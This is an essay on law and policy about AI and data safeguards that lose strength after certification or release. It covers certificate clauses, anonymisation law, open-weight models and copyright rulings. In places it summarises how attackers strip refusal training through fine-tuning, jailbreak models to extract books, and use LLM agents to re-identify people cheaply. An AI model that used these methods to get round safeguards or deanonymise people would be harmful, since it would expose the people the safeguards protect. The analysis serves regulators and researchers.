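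Private certifiers also depend on the companies that hire them. Patel cites economists who blame weaknesses in Common Criteria certification on letting the vendor choose and pay the laboratory. An AI certifier that often withdrew certificates could lose customers to a more lenient one, so a state that grants legal protection based on certificates needs to check the certifiers' work and replace those who are too lenient.

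Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a duty that no other state had imposed before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit gives an outsider regular access to evidence that an injured person would have trouble obtaining. However, an attack published the week after an audit may go unexamined for most of a year. And if auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework can pass even if its filter fails.

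### Stability against currency

Companies have good reasons to want certificates that last. Janovsky and colleagues put the cost of a Common Criteria evaluation at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the evaluation can take months or years. A company is unlikely to spend that much if a single blog post describing a new attack can void the certificate. Buyers also need time to plan, since a hospital that builds its systems around a certified product can't replace it every month. Frequent retesting hurts small companies most because the price of a test doesn't fall with their revenue.

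With long terms, however, the people whom the safeguard protects may lose a claim for damages if the certificate is still valid after the filter no longer protects them. Long terms also give a company that does nothing the same certificate as one that upgrades every week. Hesse complains that the US records do not distinguish a module patched eleven times since its validation from one left unchanged.

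Shorter certificate terms alone would not resolve the conflict. If validation takes 19 months and the certificate lasts 12, a product spends longer waiting for certification than it spends certified. Keeping certificates up to date therefore depends on quick, cheap retests that reuse earlier results, as the EUCC's reassessment does.

Much of the stability companies need is procedural. A provider can plan for new attacks if it knows how many days it will have to respond, who will test the fix, and that it won't be punished for conduct that was acceptable at the time. It can do this without a guarantee that a filter certified in March will still count as adequate in December. Customers who relied on the certificate deserve more protection than the provider, because they had no way to discover that the filter had failed.

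### A clause that combines the four methods

The following clause could appear in a statute, a certification scheme or a procurement contract. Its five-working-day period for patches comes from the EUCC, and its 48-hour period comes from the interim measure proposed earlier for serious attacks. The other periods are starting points that a legislator should adjust to how quickly laboratories can work.

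1. **Term.** The certificate names the exact system, its settings, the version of the standard and the date of the last test. It lasts 12 months, or less if the assessor calculates an earlier review date.
2. **Triggers.** The provider must inform the certifier within 24 hours after it receives a credible report of a serious attack that works on the system, or after a careful provider would have found a published one. It must also inform the certifier before it changes the model behind the safeguard.
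3. **Grace period.** After such an attack, the certificate stays in force if the provider limits the harm within 48 hours and passes a new test within 30 days. The certifier may extend the 30 days while the interim measure works. If the provider misses a deadline, the certifier suspends the certificate and records this in a public register the same day.
4. **Patches.** The provider may install a security fix immediately. The certificate covers the fixed version until the test is complete, if the provider sends it to the tester within five working days.
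5. **Reliance.** Customers who relied on the certificate in good faith are not in breach for doing so before the register showed the suspension, or for 14 days afterwards while they switch or add protection. The provider cannot use the certificate as a defence for harm that occurs after it has missed a deadline or withheld a report.
6. **New standards.** When the standard changes, existing certificates run until the end of their term, and renewals use the new version.

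The table shows how the clause would apply if the certifier issued the certificate on 1 March and the provider did nothing until its fix was ready.

| Date | What the clause requires or permits |
|---|---|
| 10 June: attack published | The periods start if a careful provider would have found the publication |
| 14 June: provider warned | The periods start at the latest now, with notice to the certifier due on 15 June and an interim measure on 16 June |
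| 16 June: no interim measure | The certifier suspends the certificate and updates the register |
| 20 June: harm | The provider cannot rely on the certificate, but a school that bought the chatbot in April is still protected |
| 5 July: fix ships | The provider sends the fix to the tester within five working days, and the certifier restores the certificate if it passes |

If the provider had restricted the affected feature by 16 June, it would have kept its certificate and might have prevented the harm. The clause therefore rewards an early response more than a perfect filter. Certificates issued in different months also expire in different months, which avoids a mass retirement like that of FIPS 140-2 and lets laboratories spread the work over a year.

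The weakest point is that the certifier may not know about the warning. If the provider conceals it, the certifier may not suspend the certificate on 16 June, and the register will still show it as valid when the person is harmed. The provider would lose its defence once the warning came to light, but customers would have kept using the filter until then. Letting researchers send reports directly to the certifier, with a copy to the provider, would mostly solve this problem. It would also cost money, because somebody at the certifier would have to read the reports, even at weekends, and work out which described real attacks.

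## Safeguards that cannot be updated after release

A provider can update a filter that runs on its own computers, but it cannot update the protection on data or models that other people have copied. If a hospital publishes anonymised records, better anonymisation next year will not protect the copies people have already downloaded. The same is true of encrypted files that a thief has copied and of AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. Attackers can work on these copies for decades without the owner noticing, and the protection does not improve in that time.

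A continuing duty still has some use when a safeguard can't be updated, because the owner can stop giving out copies and warn the people at risk. But the owner can't restore the lost protection, so a rule has to require more before release or limit who gets a copy. Lawyers have dealt with this problem longest in anonymised data.

### A "very small" risk with an end date

The US health-privacy rule, issued under the HIPAA statute, no longer protects patient data once a hospital has "de-identified" it. The hospital can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and exact dates, as long as it does not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably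 available information.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both methods in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). It gives no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can find. By the estimates it cites, date of birth, gender and five-digit postcode together single out over half of US residents, while year of birth, gender and the first three digits of the postcode single out about 0.04%. An attacker also needs a list of names to match against the records. At the time, the voter register was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same records were riskier in North Carolina, and a price cut in Wisconsin would have raised the risk there.

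The rule sets no expiry date for an expert's determination, but some experts add one. They estimate how computing power and access to other data will change, then certify the data for a limited period. According to HHS, data already released may still be adequately protected after that period ends. The hospital needs an expert to check whether future releases to the same recipient, such as monthly reports, require different treatment.

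This is correct, since nobody becomes identifiable just because a date has passed. But when a product certificate expires, buyers at least know to stop relying on the product, and the end date here doesn't work that way. Suppose an expert certifies a dataset for three years, and in the second year somebody publishes a way to identify the patients. The hospital should stop releasing the data, because it now has a reasonable basis to believe that the data can be used to identify people. A data company that already has a copy may have no duty under the rule, because the rule mainly binds health providers, insurers and their contractors.

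The list of 18 identifiers is even less responsive to new attacks. HHS takes the view that a hospital does not have "actual knowledge" merely because it has heard of studies on re-identification. That protects hospitals from having to follow every academic paper, but it also lets them keep using the list after researchers have shown how to get round it. (The guidance, HHS notes, does not itself have the force of law.)

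### The GDPR's test and *EDPS v SRB*

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely" to be used. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on factors including the cost and time needed, given the technology available at the time of the processing and technological developments. Data that do not relate to an identified or identifiable person are anonymous and fall outside the GDPR.

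"Technological developments" probably covers both those an organisation can foresee when it publishes the data and those that have occurred by the time a court looks at the case. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on the subject. The draft's factors include foreseeable technological developments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrodinger's data* (2026). But storing data is also a form of processing under the GDPR, so the test continues to apply for as long as somebody keeps a copy. Anonymous records can therefore become personal data later, even on a stranger's computer.

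The EU Court of Justice explained the test in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The case followed the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had never told them about Deloitte, and the EU's data protection supervisor agreed.

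According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the agency, which could link the codes to names, but they may not have been for Deloitte. The full judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, sets two conditions for this. Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding and unable to identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information.

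The second condition can fail over time. If a new tool lets Deloitte recognise people from how they describe their losses, the comments become personal data for Deloitte, even though the codes are as secure as before. The Court also held that data can become personal when the holder passes them to somebody who has reasonable means of identifying people. Publication gives the data to everybody, so a publisher should presumably consider the best-equipped reader it can reasonably expect, not the average one.

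The date for judging whether people are identifiable depends on the duty. The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the agency collects it, so the Court judged identifiability at that moment and from the agency's point of view. Whether Deloitte could later identify anyone therefore didn't affect the agency's duty. The duty to keep personal data secure, however, lasts as long as the processing does.

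The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025, but the existing definition is still in force. Under the proposal, information would not have counted as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify when a person is identifiable, and that negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has a position.

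The guidelines are not final either. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) says they update a 2014 opinion and were open for public comment until 30 October 2026. In *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB follows the Court in accepting that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. Lewis Silkin reports that, under the draft, an organisation cannot rely on having no wish to identify anyone, and that its means of identifying people include hiring somebody to do it, if it could easily do so.

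### What language models can identify

Re-identifying people from anonymized online accounts has become cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from the data, an AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of the users (67%). Nine out of ten names it gave were correct, and each attempt cost $1 to $4.

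The same team measured something close to decay by trying to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, using both an adapted older technique and language models. At a setting where 99% of the matches were correct, the older technique found 0.1% of the people and the language models found 45.1%. Lermen and colleagues think that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues all along, and that the models mainly reduce the cost. This matters legally because Recital 26 expressly mentions cost. Information that was safe because identifying people took hours of skilled work may no longer be safe when it takes a few dollars. The success rate is probably lower for truly anonymous accounts, because people who try to hide are harder to find than those who link their accounts openly.

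Researchers have also identified people in a dataset that a company published. In 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with identifying details removed. Tianshi Li identified 6 of 24 scientists who had discussed specific research projects. Lermen and colleagues then named 9 of 33, though they judged the matches by hand and could not be certain of them. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Each test used a different sample, so the results do not form a trend, but they do show that the risk is unevenly spread. A scientist who describes an unusual project faces a much higher risk than the 3.4% average, so an assessor should look at the most exposed people as well as the average.

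Nobody has a full list of the real interviewees, so Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models named between 47% and 48% of the people. Masking names and other specific terms, the usual remedy, did little to help. In a sample of interviews that models had identified, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% after masking. Replacing identifying details with false ones halved the average success rate, but few researchers would want falsified data.

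Two of the best-performing models were also downloadable, so even if Anthropic withdrew the interviews from its website, other people would still have both the interviews and the tools to identify the interviewees.

### When an AI model counts as anonymous

AI models can memorise parts of their training data, so a model may itself contain personal data. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), authorities have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. The law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, notes that the assessment should also account for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A company that keeps its weights secret therefore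 has to consider what would happen if they leaked.

This test makes the legal status of a model depend on the quality of known attacks. Suppose a provider tests its model in 2026 with the best extraction methods available, recovers nothing, and reasonably concludes that the model is anonymous. In 2028 a researcher publishes a method that extracts the addresses of thousands of people from it. The likelihood of extraction is no longer insignificant, so the model is no longer anonymous, even though its weights have not changed.

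The provider did not necessarily break the law in 2026, since Recital 26 refers to the technology available at the time of the processing. From 2028, however, it needs a legal basis for keeping and using the model, and people can ask it to erase their data. If it runs the model itself, it can filter the output while it trains a replacement. If the weights are public, it cannot rely on a filter, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

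Companies that built products on a downloaded copy would be in a harder position. They may suddenly hold personal data about people they have never heard of. *EDPS v SRB* offers them some protection, because the data might not be personal for a company that has no reasonable means of carrying out the attack. That defence would weaken as the attack became cheaper and easier to use.

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but the finished model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use, so the original breach does not affect that use. A successful extraction attack would end this exemption, perhaps years after other companies began to depend on the model. A buyer therefore has reason to ask which attacks the developer tried, and when.

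### Encrypted data that thieves keep

Data-breach laws usually relax notice requirements for encrypted data. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, an organisation does not have to tell the people affected by a breach if it had made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorisation, for instance by encrypting it. The US health-privacy rules require notice only for "unsecured" information, and many state laws have a similar exemption. These exemptions give companies a good reason to encrypt and spare people warnings about files that thieves cannot read.

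The exemption depends on the state of the encryption when the theft is discovered, but the thief can keep the files. In 2022 hackers copied encrypted password vaults from the password manager LastPass. Each vault's security depended on the customer's master password and on protective settings that were still weak for some old accounts. In a court filing in March 2025, US authorities linked the theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency to the stolen vaults. Customers who chose a stronger master password after the breach protected their current vault but not the stolen copy. Only changing every password inside the vault would have protected them.

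Quantum computers may cause the same problem on a far larger scale. A large enough machine could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so spies and criminals have a reason to record traffic now and decrypt it later. (Encryption of stored files with long random keys is much less exposed.) The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until such a computer exists. The organisation has a problem if

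x + y > z

Suppose medical data must stay secret for 30 years, replacing the encryption takes five years, and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12. Data that a spy records in the last year of the replacement will stay secret for only about seven of the 30 years. A duty to adopt better encryption shortens the replacement time, but it doesn't protect traffic that the spy has already recorded.

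The EDPB partly addressed this problem in its 2022 guidelines on breach notification. Under those guidelines, an organisation that did not have to report a breach at first may have to do so later if somebody obtains the encryption key or discovers a flaw in the software. The GDPR also requires organisations to document every breach, including those they do not report, so the records needed for a later report should exist. But by the time the encryption fails, the organisation may have closed or may no longer have current addresses for the people affected.

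A drafter could make the exemption conditional on the organisation recording which encryption method protected the stolen data, and notifying people if a standards agency later withdrew that method as insecure. Such a notice would often arrive in time for people to change their passwords and card numbers, but it would come too late to be of much use for a diagnosis or a genome, which nobody can change. The exemption should therefore be narrower for data that stay sensitive for a lifetime.

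### AI models that anyone can download

A developer can train a downloadable model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals with further training, and this is common. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined more than 8,000 online repositories of models that people had altered in this way. In tests, the original models complied with about a fifth of unsafe requests on average, and the altered ones with about four-fifths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards on such models are easier to remove, and that developers cannot recall the models after release.

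Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two published methods and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats before training a fairly small model. The model then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, over ten times as much as earlier methods could.

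That is real progress, but the model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. The method is also best suited to knowledge that most users never need, since a developer could hardly remove everything useful for cyberattacks from a model meant to write secure software. The 2025 test stopped at 10,000 steps, so a regulator cannot infer from it how long the protection will last against better methods or cheaper computers.

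The AI Act exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not the most powerful models, whose developers remain bound by Article 55 even if they publish the weights. Legislators noted in Recital 112 that compliance may be harder to achieve after an open release. The Code of Practice requires safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as further training, given how the developer releases the model. Developers also commit under the Code to restrict or withdraw a model that has become too dangerous, but this has little effect after an open release because they can remove the model only from their own page and cannot delete copies on other people's computers.

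The Act's duties for general-purpose models also generally don't apply to people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. Even the unsuccessful attack on the *Deep Ignorance* model used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The duties therefore stay with the original developer, who can no longer do much. The ban on AI-generated intimate images handles this better because it can apply to whoever puts the altered system on the market.

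### What open release is worth

The risk of publishing data or models that cannot be taken back has to be weighed against benefits that a hosted service cannot match. Some of these benefits exist because the release cannot be reversed. When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, hospitals and companies abroad lost access within hours. No government or company can switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own computers. The hospital also doesn't have to send its patients' data to anyone.

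Outsiders can also examine a downloadable model without asking permission. The MLCommons benchmark tested only downloadable models, and O'Brien and colleagues' work on durable safeguards depends on access to model weights. Open models also let small companies build products without paying a large competitor. Published health data have similar benefits. HHS mentions their use in comparing treatments, assessing policy and doing life sciences research, all of which can save lives.

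A new model adds little risk if people can already download equally dangerous ones, even if its safeguards fail on the first day. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one of them for biological and cyber misuse. The altered model remained less capable in these areas than o3, one of the company's hosted models, and OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what other open models could do. This is the right kind of test because it assumes that the safeguards will fail, but it would be more convincing if an independent tester made the final judgment. Legislators should also be careful with the comparison, since a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large change.

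### Protection that has to be in place beforehand

If a safeguard can't improve after release, it could start out stronger than necessary. The earlier formula for review dates assumed that the cost of an attack halves at a steady rate. Turned round, it gives the strength a safeguard needs on the day of release:

cost of an attack at release = lowest acceptable cost × 2^(years of protection ÷ years per halving)

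The table shows how many times the lowest acceptable cost the safeguard must withstand at the start.

| Years of protection needed | Cost halves every 4 months | Cost halves every 2 years | Cost halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | about 33,000 times | almost 6 times | 2 times |
| 20 | over a billion billion times | about 1,000 times | 16 times |

A margin of safety is therefore realistic if attacks improve slowly or the data soon become less sensitive, but not if a safeguard weakens as fast as an AI filter might. The calculation also ignores sudden breakthroughs, so even the low figures are optimistic. Deleting information is more reliable than disguising it, because no future tool can recover an exact birth date from a dataset that leaves it out, although it may find the date elsewhere. The same reasoning supports removing dangerous texts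 before training an AI model.

Safeguards can still be updated if access is restricted. A hospital can let approved researchers analyse records on its own computers without downloading them, and tighten the protection whenever attacks improve. A developer can offer a model as a hosted service for several months, study how people attack it, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable with the safeguards removed. The main argument for hosting the model first is that a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. However, waiting has drawbacks, mostly for researchers and small companies, so the developer should say in advance what it is waiting for.

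Contracts can restore some control over copies of data that have been shared. A recipient can promise not to identify anyone, not to pass the data on, and to delete them on request. The EDPB considered such an arrangement in 2026, when the Commission was deciding how Google should share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, even though the board called the data on users' clicks highly unique. In the letter, Talus (2026), the board's chair, warned that the measures might not be sufficient in other circumstances and asked the Commission to monitor their practical effect closely.

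A contract prohibiting misuse works when there are a few known recipients with assets and a reputation to lose, but it does not bind a hacker who steals the data from one of them. The licence on a downloadable model may also prohibit misuse, but the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model or what they do with it.

A ban on misuse binds everyone, including people who have not signed an agreement. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. Such a ban can also affect whether data count as personal under EU law. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court repeated that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, provided that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

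Without that proviso, a legislator could make any dataset legally anonymous by forbidding people to identify anyone in it. A ban probably deters insurers, employers and other companies that answer to regulators. It will do little to stop a blackmailer who, working from home, can identify someone for a few dollars without leaving a trace the publisher could notice. As such attacks become cheaper, an authority should give the ban less weight when deciding whether data are still anonymous.

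Bans can also deter people from finding out that a safeguard has failed. The UK law therefore protects researchers who test whether de-identification works. They must act in the public interest, without intending harm, and report a successful attack to the regulator or the organisation responsible, within 72 hours where feasible. Any ban on removing safeguards from AI models needs a similar exception. Otherwise a developer may publish its next model with the same weakness because outside researchers were deterred from finding and reporting it.

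## Rulings and settlements that relied on a safeguard

Nobody updates a court opinion when attacks improve, and lawyers may quote a judge's description of a filter for decades. How much this matters depends on how far the decision relied on the filter and on what somebody later wants to use the decision for.

Two judges in San Francisco issued opinions of this kind two days apart in June 2025. Each had to decide whether an AI company could train its models on books without permission. The companies relied on fair use, a defence in US copyright law for which judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

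### The filter in *Bartz*

The earlier opinion is Judge William Alsup's order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the three authors' suit mentioned near the beginning. He wrote that Anthropic's filtering software was there "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users".

The absence of infringing output supported fair use on three of the four factors. On the purpose of the use, Alsup compared the filter to Google's limits on how much of a book people could read in its book search. He found copying whole books especially reasonable because none of the text reached the public. He also found that training did not displace sales in a way that copyright law recognises, partly because the authors conceded that users received no copies.

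But Alsup's view of the filter depended on what the authors chose to argue. They sued over the training, not the chatbot's answers, so nobody had to prove that the filter worked. The order does not report any test of the filter or identify a version, although Anthropic had released seven further versions of Claude since the first. Alsup wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs, and that they could still bring that case if this ever happened. A later failure of the filter would therefore not contradict the result in *Bartz*.

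### The tests in *Kadrey*

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) includes test results. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models, which anyone can download. Meta had trained the models not to repeat certain text, including copyrighted text. Meta's expert used prompts designed to override this training and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert tested the Llama model most prone to repetition and reached 50 in 60% of her tests. She accepted that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that people could not "currently" use Llama to read the books.

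This finding was relevant to the same three factors as in *Bartz*, but it mattered most for the effect on the market, which Chhabria considered the most important factor. He rejected the authors' argument that Llama could repeat their books and so replace them because of the tests. He rejected their claim for lost licence fees for a legal reason that did not depend on any test. He found their argument that AI-written books would flood the market much more promising, but they had hardly developed it. If the tests had gone the other way, Meta would probably not have won without a trial.

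The opinion's 50-word figure can become outdated without affecting the result. In an 80,000-word novel, 50 words are about 0.06% of the text, and if a better attack extracted 500 words, that would be about 0.6%. Chhabria cited an earlier case in which Google's book search could reveal up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets without significant harm to the authors. He added that a continuous block of that size would be very different, and that a short passage can be significant if it is the heart of the book. In 1985, for example, the Supreme Court held that a magazine had infringed copyright by printing some 300 words of Gerald Ford's memoirs before they came out. A word count alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether a new attack would change the outcome.

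### What later research changes

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted long passages of books from commercial models, though results varied widely by model and book.

The models included one of Anthropic's, and the experiments began less than two months after Alsup's order. His statement that the software "ensured" clean output now looks too strong. But the research does not change what the plaintiffs alleged or show that any customer received a page of their books. Harm to sales is also doubtful, because most people who want to read a novel will find it easier to buy or borrow one than to break a chatbot's safeguards. A court could accept that attackers can beat the filter and still find that training was fair use.

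The commercial models in these tests did not include Llama. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered entire books from one Llama model. That doesn't necessarily contradict Chhabria's finding, which covers only the thirteen authors' books, because a model can memorise one book and hardly any of another. If somebody finds a way to extract the thirteen authors' books, Meta will have no good remedy, because it can't retrain the copies people have downloaded.

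### Munich: the copy inside the model

A German court gave much less weight to what reaches the user. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), its judgment in GEMA v. OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled on the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's words were, and the chatbot had replied with recognisable versions of the lyrics.

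The court held that lyrics memorised in a model are an unlawful copy in themselves, even if they are hard to extract. A perfect output filter would not make that copy lawful. Better attacks also matter under this approach, mainly as evidence. If a new attack extracts a song in 2027, that suggests the copy was in the model all along, which could support a claim about earlier years.

Liability for the chatbot's answers depends partly on how the user obtained them. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show that this was possible, it presented a riddle with 13 questions whose answers together produced lines from two of the songs. LG München I accepted that a provider might not be responsible for an output that a user provokes, but found that GEMA's plain questions were nothing like the riddle. A provider may therefore escape liability for text that only an elaborate attack can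 extract, while remaining liable for the copy in the model.

The judgment is not final. Förster (2026), a German law professor, described an appeal as pending in April. The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as before the Munich Higher Regional Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision concerns only the nine lyrics, and that the Munich judges referred to a Hungarian case before the EU Court of Justice (C-250/25) that raises some of the same questions. The ruling could therefore be overturned for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

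On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court again treated memorised works as copies inside the model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent 30 pages on American fair use because the training took place in the United States. It adds that they contradicted a British ruling on whether a model contains copies. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA alleged Suno had not yet introduced its safeguards when the suit began, and that the safeguards could at best prevent infringing outputs, not memorisation.

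### What a new attack does to a decided case

Suppose that, in the five-date case, a customer had already sued the provider over a harmful answer from the chatbot and lost in April because the judge found the filter adequate. On 10 June the stranger publishes the attack. The attack does not change all of the ruling's effects in the same way. The table covers these effects and any order the judge made about the future.

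| Effect of the April ruling | What the June attack changes |
|---|---|
| It settles the dispute about the old answer | Normally nothing |
| It may influence a new suit over an answer given in June | The customer can bring the suit, and the provider needs new evidence that its filter was adequate |
| Other lawyers cite it | The legal reasoning stands, but the description of the filter may be out of date |
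| It orders the provider to do something in future | The order stays in force until the court changes it, and either side can ask for that |

Courts rarely reopen a dispute about past events after ruling on it. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) allows a US court to do so because of new evidence, but the losing party must ask within a year of the judgment and show that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered the evidence in time. A weakness discovered after the ruling is arguably new evidence, since the weakness already existed at the time in dispute. But it will not help a customer who lost if the court was deciding whether the provider had been careful, because an attack that nobody knew about is poor evidence of carelessness.

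*Bartz* and *Kadrey* each decided only part of a case, and under Rule 54(b) a judge may revise such an order at any time before a judgment on all the claims. The parties in *Bartz* settled before that happened. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading books from pirate sites, which Alsup's ruling had not excused. The plaintiffs gave up claims about past conduct but kept any claims about infringing outputs, so the settlement, like the order, leaves the question of outputs open.

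Bringing a new claim is the main way to deal with a safeguard that weakens later. In *Lucky Brand v. Marcel* (2020), the Supreme Court said that an earlier judgment generally does not bar claims about events after the first suit began. A separate rule can stop a party from rearguing a fact that a court has already decided, but only if the court needed that fact to reach its result and the important facts have not changed. If the judge never said whether the ruling depended on the safeguard, the parties to a later case may spend months arguing about it.

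The opinions in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* do not bind other judges, who follow them only as far as they find them persuasive. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria stressed that his ruling affects the rights of only the thirteen authors who sued. New attack methods could disprove the statement that Llama reveals only trivial fragments of a book, but they would not affect the legal principle that a model that reveals so little does little harm to sales.

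### Changing an order about the future

Rule 60(b)(5) allows a federal court to change a judgment if applying it "prospectively is no longer equitable". The provision covers orders governing future conduct, not compensation for past harm. It would not help the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* either, because the ruling for Meta does not order anyone to do anything.

The leading case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Prisoners in Boston had sued over conditions in an old jail, and in 1979 the authorities agreed to build a new one with a separate cell for each prisoner. The number of prisoners then grew much faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking to change an agreed court order must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and that the new terms must be suitably tailored to that change. A change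 in the facts may be enough if it makes compliance much more onerous, the order unworkable, or enforcement harmful to the public.

A court will ordinarily refuse to modify an order on the basis of events the parties actually anticipated. Everyone who negotiates over an AI filter today knows that somebody will find a new jailbreak. If a provider promised to block all song lyrics and later sought a milder duty because attackers had improved, it would have trouble claiming that it hadn't anticipated the improvement. It might have a stronger case if the attack were of a completely new kind, or if it could now comply only by blocking a large share of harmless requests.

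The FTC's test is stricter. Someone who wants an order changed must show either that the public interest requires it, or that changed circumstances have removed the need for the order or made it unfair. In 2021 Scott Zuckerman and his company, which sold an app called SpyFone for secretly monitoring other people's phones, accepted an FTC order that banned them from the surveillance business. The order also required a security programme and outside assessments for any business of Zuckerman's that collects personal information online. In June 2025 he asked the FTC to cancel or relax the order, arguing that SpyFone had closed and that the duties burdened his new businesses. The FTC refused because the closure was a foreseeable result of the ban and his new businesses still collected a lot of personal data.

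In *Rufo*, the Supreme Court had refused to require that a change be unforeseeable, because nobody can be expected to predict everything that might happen during the life of an order. The FTC does exclude foreseeable changes, and in its order it cites the "repose and finality" of its decisions as a reason to demand a lot from anyone who wants one reopened. Under that test, a company could hardly ever use a new jailbreak to justify relaxing its duties, which seems right. But the agency can also reopen an order itself if changed facts or the public interest require it. That power matters more when safeguards weaken, since weaker safeguards usually call for stricter terms.

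The Munich order against OpenAI prohibits copying the lyrics "as happened" in models 4 and 4o, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Before the judgment, OpenAI had withdrawn model 4 from its German chatbot and presented model 5. German courts generally extend such an order to later conduct that is the same in substance, so a new model that repeats the lyrics would probably breach it too. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may take several measures together, including output filters and retraining. If attackers then get past the filter, a fine would still require some fault on OpenAI's part, and the court might treat an elaborate attack as the user's responsibility. That is a reasonable way to share the risk, but a filter does not address the part of the order that concerns the copy in the model.

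### What a judge should record

A judge can prevent much of the later confusion with one paragraph that identifies the safeguard's version, the tests on record, and whether the outcome depends on them. For example:

> Both experts tested version 4.2 of the service, with its output filter switched on, between 3 and 14 February. In 2,000 attempts, half of them designed to defeat the filter, neither obtained more than 50 consecutive words of the plaintiff's book. This finding applies only to that version and that book. Without it, I would have sent the question of lost sales to a jury.

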